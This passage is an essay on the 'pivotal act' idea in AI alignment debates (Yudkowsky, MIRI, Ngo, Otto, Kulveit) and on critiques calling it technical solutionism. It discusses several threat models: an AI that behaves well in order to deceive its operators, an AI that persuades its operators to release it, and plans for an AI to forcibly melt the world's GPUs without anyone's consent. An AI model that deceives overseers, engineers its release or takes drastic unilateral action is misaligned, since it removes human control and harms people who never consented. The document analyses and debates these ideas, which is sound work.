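# Pivotal Acts and the Charge of Technical Solutionism in Early AI Alignment Thinking

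## What a pivotal act is and what technical solutionism means

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) risk, a pivotal act is a single decisive step that takes humanity off a path likely to end in catastrophe. In the most debated version, someone uses the first controllable, very capable AI to prevent anyone else from building one that kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to develop the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Critics charge the idea with technical solutionism, which means assuming that technology can solve a problem, without first asking whether the problem is fundamentally political or social.

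Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers in this debate usually mean AI that is also powerful enough to threaten humanity. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. The worry behind the debate is that someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to align it.

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. One careful developer does not end it, because even if the first company to build AGI aligns it well, the fifth may not, and that mistake would kill everyone. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and cannot have one until the acute risk period is over. In MIRI's view,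 ending that period takes some powerful technology, and the most likely way to get it soon enough is AGI itself, limited to a small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI called this system "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with no more capabilities than the job requires. It later added a note to clarify that the term does not mean a barely aligned AGI. In this argument, a pivotal act is whatever ends the acute risk period.

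### Arbital's definition

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition doesn't mention AI, force or rivals. On that timescale, what matters is whether intelligent life from Earth gets a good future at all, and very little of what people ordinarily call important affects that.

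Until late 2021, the page also used "pivotal" for disasters, so an AI that exterminated humanity would have qualified. Researchers kept wanting a word for only the good events. The page now reserves "pivotal" for events that secure a good outcome or drastically raise its probability, and it calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes".

Yudkowsky marked the term as "guarded", asking readers not to stretch its meaning. He was concerned about cases where someone presents a project as vital to survival, others show that it isn't, and the proposer then argues that it is still relevant through a longer chain of effects. One of his examples is an AI sealed so tightly that it can only report whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs in standard set theory. Such a machine would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but mathematics has plenty of other inputs, and nobody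 can name a theorem that would save the world if we knew it was provable. In another example, a funder offers grants for AI safety and gets a paper on unemployed truck drivers. The grantseeker argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

An AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times human speed, so that they got through a century of thinking in under four days. Arbital counts this as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, because they had been racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would now have practically unlimited time to check their work.

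The page also compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards, which stand for lesser AI systems such as voice assistants or brilliant chess programs. Dealing continues after one of these lesser cards. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A joker that prevents any ace from ever being dealt would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that slows the deal by 1% is not, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, even though that would be an improvement.

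The page sets no threshold for a pivotal act between one percentage point and eighty. Yudkowsky concedes that sorting interventions this way would be unnecessary if anyone could put solid numbers on each one. Sixteen cards worth five points each would together add as much as the 10-to-90 card, but the definition has no name for them.

| Arbital's verdict | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Potentially pivotal | Human intelligence enhancement so strong that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones; a limited AI that uploads researchers, or prevents all hostile superintelligences, or builds nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
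| Borderline | A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of IQ 120 |
| Not significant on this scale | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

The world government entry bears most on solutionism because it is the only political arrangement in the table. The page doesn't explain why it calls this entry borderline. In the deck-of-cards analogy, a regime that reliably stopped every dangerous AI would be the joker, so the doubt is presumably about whether a real government would succeed. The AI entry avoids that doubt only because of its wording. It describes an AI that *prevents* hostile superintelligences, which assumes success, while the government entry describes an institution without saying whether it succeeds. The page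 adds that, in the nice case, the AI's prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable.

The guard against stretching the term also applies to diplomacy. Yudkowsky lists friendliness between nations among the broad common goods that a project can contribute to without earning the label "pivotal". A campaign for a treaty works largely by contributing to such goods. A treaty that held might count as a pivotal act, but most of the work towards it would not, for the same reason as the truck-driver paper.

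The definition also helps in designing a task AGI, which carries out limited, specified tasks. A sovereign AI, by contrast, would act on its own judgement and shape the long-run future according to human values. Limits make a system safer to build, but it is trivial to make a system perfectly safe if it need not accomplish anything (Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it). So the designer looks for a pivotal act that an AI could perform without needing other, more dangerous abilities.

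### The narrower meaning most people use

In the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) thought that most people had picked up the term from context and never read the article that defined it. Raemon recalled hearing it discussed only from 2020 onward, and much more after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021.

They understood a pivotal act as an AI-enabled step that forcibly shuts down every other dangerous AI project, with melting the world's AI chips as the stock example. Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people hear the phrase as a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". Andrew Critch, a researcher who published two critiques of pivotal acts in 2022, is closer to Arbital's billion-year definition. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes "a single,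 large world-changing act" that is enough to move humanity onto a safer path, though this wording is more explicit than Arbital's that there is a *single* act.

The broad and narrow meanings each cover acts that the other excludes. Uploading fifty researchers is pivotal by Arbital's definition even though it doesn't shut anyone down. Destroying every rival's hardware fits the popular meaning, but Arbital's definition excludes it if the rivals rebuild within a few years and nobody has used the time. Raemon complained about people who stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. One reply clarified that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for turning those years into a lasting good outcome. Another commenter had raised this with people in person, and they seemed not to have realized that they needed the second plan.

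Under Arbital's definition, an act must also succeed to be pivotal. If a forced shutdown starts a nuclear war that wrecks the future, it is not a pivotal act in that sense, whatever its planners intended. Planners who choose a shutdown therefore can't guarantee that it will be pivotal.

This matters because an argument can switch from one meaning to the other. On the broad reading, "humanity needs a pivotal act" is close to a truism, since getting out of great danger takes something that greatly improves the odds. But it doesn't support the disputable strategic claim that somebody must use AGI to shut down the other projects.

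Some readers doubt even the truism. One commenter replying to Raemon suggested dropping the term, arguing that it nudges people towards heroic interventions. The commenter argued that AI safety will mostly work the way nuclear plant safety does, by adding layers of defence at many points. Someone answered in the same thread that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, so a rule of thumb about complex systems cannot establish whether AGI is an exception. Another reader stopped partway through the Arbital page, about 95% sure that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

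From here on, "pivotal act" alone is used in the narrow sense of an AI-enabled step that stops all other dangerous AI projects, and "pivotal act in Arbital's sense" refers to the broad one. Neither sense requires the act to be unilateral, meaning done by one actor without the consent of the others affected. MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration, and consent would look very different in those two cases.

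### From the technological fix to solutionism

People criticised the use of technology as a substitute for politics long before the debate about AGI, and one of the founding texts of that criticism defends the practice. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, Johnston (2018) traces the phrase "technological fix" to 1965 and to Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg promoted engineering as a general way around problems that others considered social, political or cultural.

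*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that social problems are hard to solve because someone must persuade a great many people to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. By comparison, mobilising the Manhattan Project was fairly simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore looked for technologies that reduce or remove the need for persuasion. The intra-uterine device requires motivation only once, whereas the contraceptive pill requires it every day. Desalination can supply water to people who will not save it. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because people's wish to stay alive could deter them from fighting without making them more tolerant.

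A pivotal act is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense. Instead of solving the extremely hard social problem of persuading every AI developer on Earth to hold back indefinitely, someone would build one machine that makes the persuasion unnecessary. That is a technical problem, and it looks more like the Manhattan Project.

But Weinberg acknowledged the method's limits. He called the bomb's peace "metastable", because an aggressor still had an advantage and because the gap between rich and poor nations would have to close eventually. He proposed more technology for both problems, civil defence for the first and cheap nuclear energy for the second. He granted that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, that carrying out a fix requires social action, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought its greatest service was perhaps to buy time. MIRI wanted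 much the same from its stable period, so someone can defend a pivotal act as a fix in Weinberg's modest sense without believing that it would abolish politics.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, gave the complaint the name "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt published by Policy Options, he uses the word for an ideology that recasts complex social situations as neatly defined problems with computable solutions. He told Schüll in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* that he came across the word while reading about urban planning. Morozov says he means more by it than using a technological fix where it won't work. He also means the earlier error of presuming to know what the problem is. He would rather keep some of what solutionists want to remove, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics.

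That last part applies poorly to AI risk, since human extinction is not a virtue in disguise. The question of how to state the problem does apply. "Some lab will build a misaligned AGI" and "companies and states are racing each other to build AGI" can describe the same danger, but a machine looks like the natural answer to the first and an agreement like the natural answer to the second. Morozov also denies that urgency by itself makes a technological answer legitimate, which is awkward for an argument that relies so heavily on urgency. He warns that quick fixes, by promising cheap and almost immediate results, can drain support from more demanding reforms. His example is online courses, which cost-conscious university administrators may prefer to teaching that produces fewer graduates per dollar. He conceded to Schüll that solutionism is part of normal problem-solving, so proposing a technology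 is not wrong in itself.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that is easier to check. It describes a "solutionism trap" for researchers who try to make machine-learning systems fair, which is the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Even careful designers can fall into it by starting from the algorithm and taking in more and more of the social setting without ever asking whether to build the system. The paper also describes a "ripple effect trap", in which designers overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. A judge who sees a computed risk score may defer to it or resent it, and a court that gets used to scores for dangerousness may lose sight of rehabilitation. Courtroom software is very different from AGI, but people react to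 new tools outside courtrooms too.

Some technological fixes do work. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say when, in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules:

1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
2. People can judge its effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria.
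3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all the rules, and they work even in an American health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call notoriously dysfunctional. They contrast this with teaching children to read, where no method has stayed dominant and a century of effort has produced no compelling evidence of improvement. Sarewitz says nobody should expect or advertise success in the short or medium term for a project that does not meet the rules. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the rules as a screening procedure within a wider process of choosing technologies and policies, which seems about the right weight to give them here.

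Like a vaccine, a pivotal act is appealing because it is supposed to work despite bad institutions. An AI that physically prevented every rival AGI would satisfy the cause-and-effect rule, at least in theory. Judging the result would be harder, because people could agree that no hostile AI had appeared and still argue for decades about whether one ever would have. The hardest rule to satisfy is the one that requires an existing core, since there is no aligned AGI to improve on. By these rules, a pivotal act is long-term research with a significant chance of failure, which makes it poorly suited to an emergency.

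### Four tests

"Solutionist" bundles several accusations, and a proposal can be guilty of one and innocent of another. Four questions separate them.

1. **Did proponents compare political alternatives?** The trap that Selbst and colleagues describe is a failure to consider an answer without technology. Someone who weighed treaties and regulation and judged them worse has avoided it, even if the judgement was mistaken.
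2. **Did they expect the act to settle political questions or to postpone them?** Buying time, as Weinberg put it, is a much smaller ambition than replacing politics, and it leaves people with decisions to make afterwards.
3. **Were they right that politics would be too slow?** If governments can stop dangerous projects in time, the case for a pivotal act loses its main premise. If they can't, pointing out that the plan bypasses politics does not supply a better one.
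4. **Does the plan itself damage politics?** A pivotal act that nobody ever carries out could still do harm, by drawing effort away from agreements or by frightening rivals into hurrying.

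## The argument that only a decisive act with AI can end the danger

The case for a pivotal act works by elimination. Its proponents consider the other ways in which the danger from AGI might end, reject each one, and keep what is left. Yudkowsky never published it as a numbered proof, but his writing and conversations from 2021 and 2022 support this reconstruction:

1. AGI is lethal by default. With present methods, whoever builds a powerful enough one can't stop it from killing everyone. *(Technical.)*
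2. Several groups will be able to build it within a short time of one another. *(Mostly technical, since it depends on how fast chips and algorithms spread, but also a forecast that no government will stop the spread.)*
3. One careful group does not protect the world from a careless one. *(Technical.)*
4. Persuasion and regulation will not stop every group in time. *(A political forecast.)*
5. So, if humanity is to survive, the first aligned system must do something that does stop them. *(The conclusion.)*

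In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting catastrophe posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks present techniques are nowhere near meeting even this low bar. He expects that people could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries. But he argues that a failure with a powerful enough system kills everybody, so the first attempt with such a system has to succeed. Tests on weaker systems may miss problems that appear only in stronger ones, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its operators. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* starts from capability, arguing that once people can build an AI that does science and engineering in general, such an AI will probably outperform them by a wide margin almost at once.

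Yudkowsky's estimates of the leader's head start vary, but all are short. In September 2021 he debated Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, on a chat server that MIRI had set up. In the first published transcript, they start from Yudkowsky's best case, in which only a few actors have AGI for three months to two years. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He gives reasons for expecting the capability to spread (chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms) but doesn't derive the numbers. The numbers matter because a government can do very little in three months and could do much more in ten years.

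Yudkowsky illustrates the premise about careless groups with a sponge, which is a safe system but would not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He chose that lab because, he wrote, its leaders vocally disdained all talk of AGI safety. The premise assumes that defence fails, although it sounds like plain logic. If an aligned AGI doing ordinary work could protect people from a hostile one, nobody would need to stop the hostile one from existing. Yudkowsky expects people to have no chance to respond. In his standard scenario, a hostile AI secretly spreads microscopic machines around the world, and everyone falls dead within the same second.

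### Why a weaker AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky denies that an AI too weak to hurt anyone could prevent every other AGI from destroying the world. He calls this imagined alternative to using a powerful, dangerous AI a "pivotal weak act".

He argues that people need the AI because they can't stop every other project by themselves. If they could, they could start today, but the other projects have people of about the same ability who don't want to be stopped. So the AI has to contribute something its operators could not have worked out, and an AI that can do that is too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. His example of an act that would fail is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to post scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks that would be cool, but that some lab would still destroy the world six months later.

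Yudkowsky also doesn't think developers could train only the one ability they need. An AI that learns to drive red cars can drive blue cars too, because the skill is the same. Nor could the AI learn the task through repeated failure. It can lose a million games of Go in training at little cost, but a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. It couldn't make a thousand attempts at destroying the world's GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI) either, because people would notice. The system would therefore have to do something in the real world that was very different from its training. Yudkowsky compares the system to a nuclear core that would melt down if its operators didn't actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

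This is a good argument against many particular proposals, but it doesn't prove that every proposal fails. Its weakest step is the one from "people can't do this now" to "this takes dangerous thinking". Some work is within human ability but too slow or too expensive, and a large number of limited AIs might do it cheaply. Ngo made the related point in the dialogues that people can get much more out of narrow systems by filling the gaps in what they do. Yudkowsky also left some room for surprise, telling Ngo that if anyone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs of mathematical theorems, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. In *AGI Ruin*, he claims that people have looked for a pivotal weak act without finding one, and that there was never any reason to expect one.

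Mathematics was a useful test case because Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far AI could advance before it became dangerous. Ngo expected AI to surpass people at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling well short of AGI. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange later that month, the two partly agreed. Yudkowsky was comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachines that protein-based factories could build. He thought these were very different levels of problem, and that only the second led to a pivotal act. Since both men accepted that an AI might prove the hypothesis, such a proof would not show which of them was right about nanotechnology.

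### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning or melting all the world's GPUs. In the 2021 version, an AGI designs self-replicating machines, too small to see, that spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he didn't plan to have machines destroy every GPU on Earth, and that this wasn't the best option. The machines would have to find every GPU in an enormously complicated environment without harming anything else, which he said would take far more alignment work than necessary. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but didn't say what it was. He said that every act powerful enough to end the danger lies outside the Overton window (the range of policies that people will seriously discuss), and called this a separate social problem. With the GPU example, he could discuss how much power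 was required and truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't intend to do it.

*AGI Ruin* repeats this openly and calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required. Yudkowsky says it has to be an overestimate, because if nothing weaker than burning all GPUs would work, that would be the minimal pivotal act and the right answer, and he could no longer deny advocating it. He also tests alignment proposals by asking how they would align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many fail because they apply only to systems too weak to do anything on that scale, or because a system that could would not be easy to align.

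The example illustrates the scale of a pivotal act well enough, but it is less reassuring, because Yudkowsky disowned only that particular act and not others like it. He said that his preferred alternative was also outside the Overton window, and since he kept it private, nobody could judge whether governments or the public would find it more acceptable. Readers who thought he wanted to do something drastic to other people's property without asking them had misread the example, but they may have been right about the kind of act he favored.

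### Choosing the act that is easiest to align

Ngo first countered with a peaceful proposal to use the AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. He argued that solving intellectual problems should be safer than changing the world directly, and that an AI might understand the world far better than people do but be much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

Yudkowsky replied that using an AI to solve alignment would itself require extreme levels of alignment. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. Anyone who could align an AI that well should first do something else that requires less alignment. He also rejected the distinction between thinking and acting. If a powerful unaligned mind can affect the world through its outputs, it doesn't matter that its programmers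 call the task intellectual.

This reply rests on a rule for choosing between pivotal acts, which Yudkowsky has called the Principle of Minimality. Developers should choose whichever sufficient act is easiest to align, meaning the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. He told Ngo that the first workable alignment method would probably be about 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and 2% getting it to think about the one dangerous topic it did need without killing anyone. One of his tactics was to limit how much the system can attend to at once, raise the limit slowly, and stop as soon as the system can do the task. He didn't think such tactics would make the problem safe, even combined.

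The dialogue contains enough verdicts to show how the rule sorts candidates:

| Proposed use of AI | What the AI must be good at | Yudkowsky's verdict in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove theorems | Formal mathematics | Plausibly much easier to make safe, but no known proof would save the world |
| Melt all GPUs | Nanotechnology, used everywhere in the open environment | Powerful enough, but needlessly hard to align |
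| Solve alignment | Writing AI code and modelling people | More dangerous than engineering nanosystems |
| Convince world leaders of the danger | Superhuman persuasion | Just about the worst domain to try to align |
| Monitor every AGI project | Not much | Politically infeasible, or too weak in any feasible form |

The ranking depends on what happens inside the AI, not on consent, legality or damage to property. An act that works through persuasion ranks low, because an AI that can persuade anyone of the truth can also persuade its operators to release it. An act that works on matter, without involving people's minds, ranks higher. This makes sense if the main risk is that the AI kills everyone, since public consent wouldn't help after that. But the ranking also favours acts that bypass politics, whatever anyone thinks of governments.

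### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

A pivotal act does not have to be destructive. In Arbital's uploading example, the act speeds up research, as Ngo wanted, but people do the thinking. The AI is good at nanotechnology, and its designers have restricted it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them fast with as little error as possible. The AI has to work out how to build the device without simulating a whole brain as a test. The operators then use the device to upload fifty researchers.

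At 10,000 times normal speed, each researcher experiences 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for every day outside. Fifty of them complete 500,000 researcher-years in a calendar year. Even if the leader has only three months before someone else builds AGI, the low end of the range Yudkowsky gave Ngo, each researcher has about 2,500 years.

Those totals somewhat overstate the plan's benefits. Half a million people working for a year would have more varied ideas, and make more varied mistakes, than fifty people doing the same number of researcher-years. The outside world also would not speed up, so the researchers would wait more than 800 years of their own time for an experiment that takes a month on ordinary hardware. The advantage is therefore greatest for theory and for checking arguments. Still, Yudkowsky says that theory and unhurried checking are much of what is missing when a first mistake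 is fatal.

Uploading fifty researchers attacks nobody, but it doesn't stop other AI projects. If the researchers solved alignment, someone would still have to get every other project to use the solution, or use an aligned AI to stop the projects that refused. Uploading the researchers delays that choice and gives them centuries to prepare for it.

The brain scanner example doesn't avoid the technical danger. An AI that can build a brain scanner from molecular machinery poses similar risks to one that can build GPU-destroying machines, although its task is more contained. The example is best understood as an answer to the complaint that every pivotal act is an act of aggression, not to the complaint that every pivotal act needs an AI nobody knows how to make safe.

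### Ngo's doubts about the framing, and the political forecast

Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was finding hope in his own uncertainty, and that he should say what he knew that gave him reason to expect alignment to succeed. Ngo agreed that this was fair, but said the problem seemed to come from the pivotal-act framing, which "builds in doom by default". If survival requires one enormous feat, modest improvements count as failure, and anyone hopeful must immediately produce a complete rescue plan. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the framing, but Ngo chose to work within it for the time being, and the conversation moved on to how minds pursue goals.

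Ngo suggested two acts that would work through governments. AI could help monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to run a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs frightening enough to make key decision-makers hold back progress. Yudkowsky answered that countries have not historically behaved as the monitoring plan requires, and that feasible monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked why, if the plan could work, it shouldn't be done now, since the AI contributes so little to it, though he added that nobody should try because it would backfire badly. Ngo said that digging into geopolitics wasn't the best use of their time.

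He returned to the subject in his written statement, comparing possible measures by how much competent effort they would take. He thought governments and society would probably put as much effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, and plausibly, though not likely, as much as into fighting climate change. He expected the evidence to become more persuasive as examples of misaligned AI accumulated. But he conceded that the measures he had listed would take too much effort to justify his optimism.

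Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. In comments that Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published with the dialogues, he noted that COVID had killed six hundred thousand Americans but barely changed American institutions. He thought that after an AI disaster, agencies might well demand bigger budgets without doing anything effective. He also rejected a comparison between banning AI and banning chemical weapons. People found chemical weapons awful and nobody was making a fortune from the factories, he argued, whereas an AI ban would have to close profitable facilities in allied countries. He thought such a ban would take something like the effort of a world war, including credible threats of force against former allies.

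Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat, now thinking that controlling AI chips might take the level of cooperation seen in the First World War rather than the Second. The two also agreed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, rebuilding that capacity would probably take more than two years but less than ten.

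That exchange, a few comments over about ten days, changed Yudkowsky's political forecast more than anything else in the debate. This suggests that the forecast depended partly on industry facts he hadn't yet considered, and not only on a settled view of human nature. It doesn't show that a ban would work, since he still expected other countries to copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology.

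In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what could be learned from nuclear arms control. Ngo said that if someone in the 1930s had described the next eighty years of nuclear history to Yudkowsky, he would have called it insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well because not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges are hard to build, and nobody gains from starting a nuclear war. He thought AGI had none of these advantages. Everyone would have a reason to keep turning it up, because it would produce "streams of gold" until, at some unpredictable setting, it destroyed the world. Software improvements would also keep reducing the hardware it needed.

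Shulman argued from the same history that the success of arms control depended on how much the great powers cared about the weapons and whether they could check on each other. The biological weapons ban failed completely, and after agreeing to it the Soviet Union built the largest bioweapons programme ever. That treaty had no provisions for verification because the great powers didn't care much about the weapons. The nuclear and chemical agreements did have verification, and he said that it worked.

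Ngo chose not to argue about government competence directly. He thought that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about it came from other disagreements, partly because Yudkowsky expected AI to advance faster. Forecasts of how governments will respond do depend on forecasts of AI progress. If AI goes from unimpressive to lethal within a few months, even competent governments will have no warning and no time to act. If it takes a decade and causes visible accidents along the way, the same governments might do a great deal. Someone who rejects the fast timetable therefore has much less reason to accept that regulation will fail. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI and moderated the debate, listed how easy it would be to end the acute risk period "by use of politics or nonscary AI systems alone" as one of two big points still in dispute.

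### Advice to the companies

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later drew on this argument when asked what MIRI's plan was. He recommended that the groups at the frontier of AI development aim for a pivotal act, choosing the one that was easiest to align among those that would end the acute risk period. He considered it crucial for any organisation trying to build AGI to have a plan for aligning and deploying it. MIRI itself had no organisational plan for solving alignment at that point, but was looking for promising ideas and helping to fund them. Bensinger stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

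He had shown some caution about how people might take such ideas. In a note to the dialogues, Bensinger and colleagues refer readers to an essay on why good ends don't justify harmful means among humans, and to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take a risky step alone. Even if they all mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so the step happens more often than it should.

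One reader accepted that humanity might need a pivotal act but objected to Bensinger's advice. The reader argued that carrying one out would take extremely good judgement, and that the people racing to build more capable AI had already shown bad judgement.

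## The charge that a pivotal act turns a political problem into an engineering one

Many critics of pivotal acts agree with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone, but they dispute what he concludes from his political forecast. He expects that persuasion and regulation won't stop every AGI project in time, so he concludes that an aligned AI has to stop them. The critics answer that stopping people is a political act, even if an AI does it.

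On LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, a commenter called dr_s made the point most bluntly in response to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (Otto, 2023). Otto accepted Yudkowsky's premise that one safe AI protects nobody while other people can still build a dangerous one, but noticed that the leading labs didn't seem to be planning a pivotal act. Without one, Otto argued, even an aligned AGI would leave the danger in place, and governments would have to control hardware or data to keep unsafe developers out. Controls strong enough to stop everyone except a few trusted labs could stop those labs too, and then humanity could survive without solving alignment.

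### An agreement or a weapon

dr_s wrote that the notion of a pivotal act "tries to turn a political problem into a technological one". A rule against building AGI restricts human freedom, and dr_s saw only two ways to impose it. People can agree to it, with some means for the majority to enforce it on holdouts, and that is regulation. Or a minority can use overwhelming power to make everyone else comply, and for that it needs a weapon. dr_s granted that the weapon needn't kill anyone and that the trade might look good to a utilitarian. But people don't like having weapons pointed at them, even when the maker assures them that it's for their own good.

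On this view, getting consent first doesn't answer the charge. If the world agreed on a pivotal act, the agreement itself would be regulation, and the AI would only supply a police force of tiny machines. Using that force worldwide would still be close to an act of war against any country that hadn't signed.

This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on the technology failing. Even if the AI works perfectly and melts only the GPUs it should, somebody has still decided that nobody else may build AGI, and has enforced that decision on people who had no say in it.

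Regulation and pivotal acts are less different than they first look, since dr_s's version of regulation also ends with a majority forcing a minority to obey. Another commenter broadly accepted dr_s's account of the politics of pivotal acts, but pointed out that regulation strong enough to make it impossible to train a dangerous AI across many consumer devices also looks authoritarian. dr_s agreed and described the situation as a choice between bad options.

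How intrusive regulation or a pivotal act would be depends heavily on how much hardware AGI needs. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch the data centres and leave everyone else alone. If networked home computers are enough, a government has to know what people are doing at home, but an AI carrying out a pivotal act would also have to find and disable those computers. Critics therefore can't assume that the political route is gentle, though the reply isn't a reason to prefer pivotal acts to regulation.

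The remaining difference is accountability. A legislature can repeal a law and a court can hear an appeal, but nobody has described a way to appeal against self-replicating machines. The political approach could lose even this advantage. One reader told Otto that a regime able to prevent AGI reliably and permanently would have to be more stable than any state so far, and that democracies divide power because they assume officials will misuse it. The reader couldn't picture an institution that could stop AGI indefinitely but couldn't also silence dissidents. Otto was much less worried, expecting people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression while some industries and researchers lost the freedom to do certain things, which is not unusual. Otto's expectation seems right for rules about large data centres but doubtful for rules about laptops.

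### Objections from the same thread

dr_s's first comment had been easier to answer. It imagined a lab explaining that its AGI would do "something" to stop dangerous AGIs, whatever the machine thought best. A reader called this a misunderstanding, because Yudkowsky introduced pivotal acts to make people say exactly how they would use an early AGI, in contrast to plans that leave the decision to the AI. The correction is accurate, and it answers a complaint about recklessness. It doesn't answer the complaint about consent, since a lab with a precise plan to melt GPUs is still making the decision for everyone. Yudkowsky's refusal to name his preferred act didn't help either. When someone mentioned it, dr_s replied that keeping the act secret might make it sound even more ominous.

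In a later reply, a commenter defended the person who finds themselves able to act. The commenter argued that if you have a button that melts all GPUs, other people have already failed to coordinate, because a world that had coordinated would never have let you build it, and so you should pick the least bad outcome still available. This argument works reasonably well for someone who already has the button, but less well for someone deciding years earlier whether to build it, when coordination hasn't yet failed and the decision may affect whether it does.

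Other readers of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* thought there were options besides regulation and a pivotal act. One argued that an aligned AI could outgrow any later rival. An AI that people trusted to do research and run industry and security forces could take unclaimed resources in space, and its wealth would pay for defences such as physical barriers against bioweapons and software with no undiscovered flaws. It wouldn't have to violate any state's sovereignty, though it might break the Outer Space Treaty. On this account, people want pivotal acts only because they expect AI to be capable of some drastic act long before anyone can trust it to grow like this. The need for a ban after AGI would then come almost entirely from a failure of technical alignment.

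This reader thinks the political problem exists because the technical one remains unsolved, which is nearly the reverse of dr_s's view that people are disguising a political problem as a technical one.

The exchange that followed gives some support to dr_s, because within two replies a proposal meant to leave every state's sovereignty alone had become an arms control problem. Otto replied that most people would find an AI growing in space frightening and would want to rein it in, and that an AI aligned with people would have to take their fear seriously. The reader then acknowledged that such growth might let one country safely disarm its rivals, so countries would have to make verifiable deals or expand as fast as possible.

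### Kulveit's "wrong-way reduction"

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the concept in 2022 for a different reason. He was the commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* who wanted to drop the term and compared AI safety to nuclear plant safety. He called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidy but harder one and feeling that you have made progress.

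Kulveit understood the appeal of pivotal acts. Reducing the risk from AI is confusing work, and it's a relief to brainstorm a clear story about nanobots that destroy GPUs. To show how unusual such stories are, he challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

In his nuclear comparison, heroic interventions can work. Firefighters can save a failing reactor by bringing emergency cooling, and a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the plant safely. He claimed only that most safety comes from engineers who intervene at many points so that one failure doesn't lead to another.

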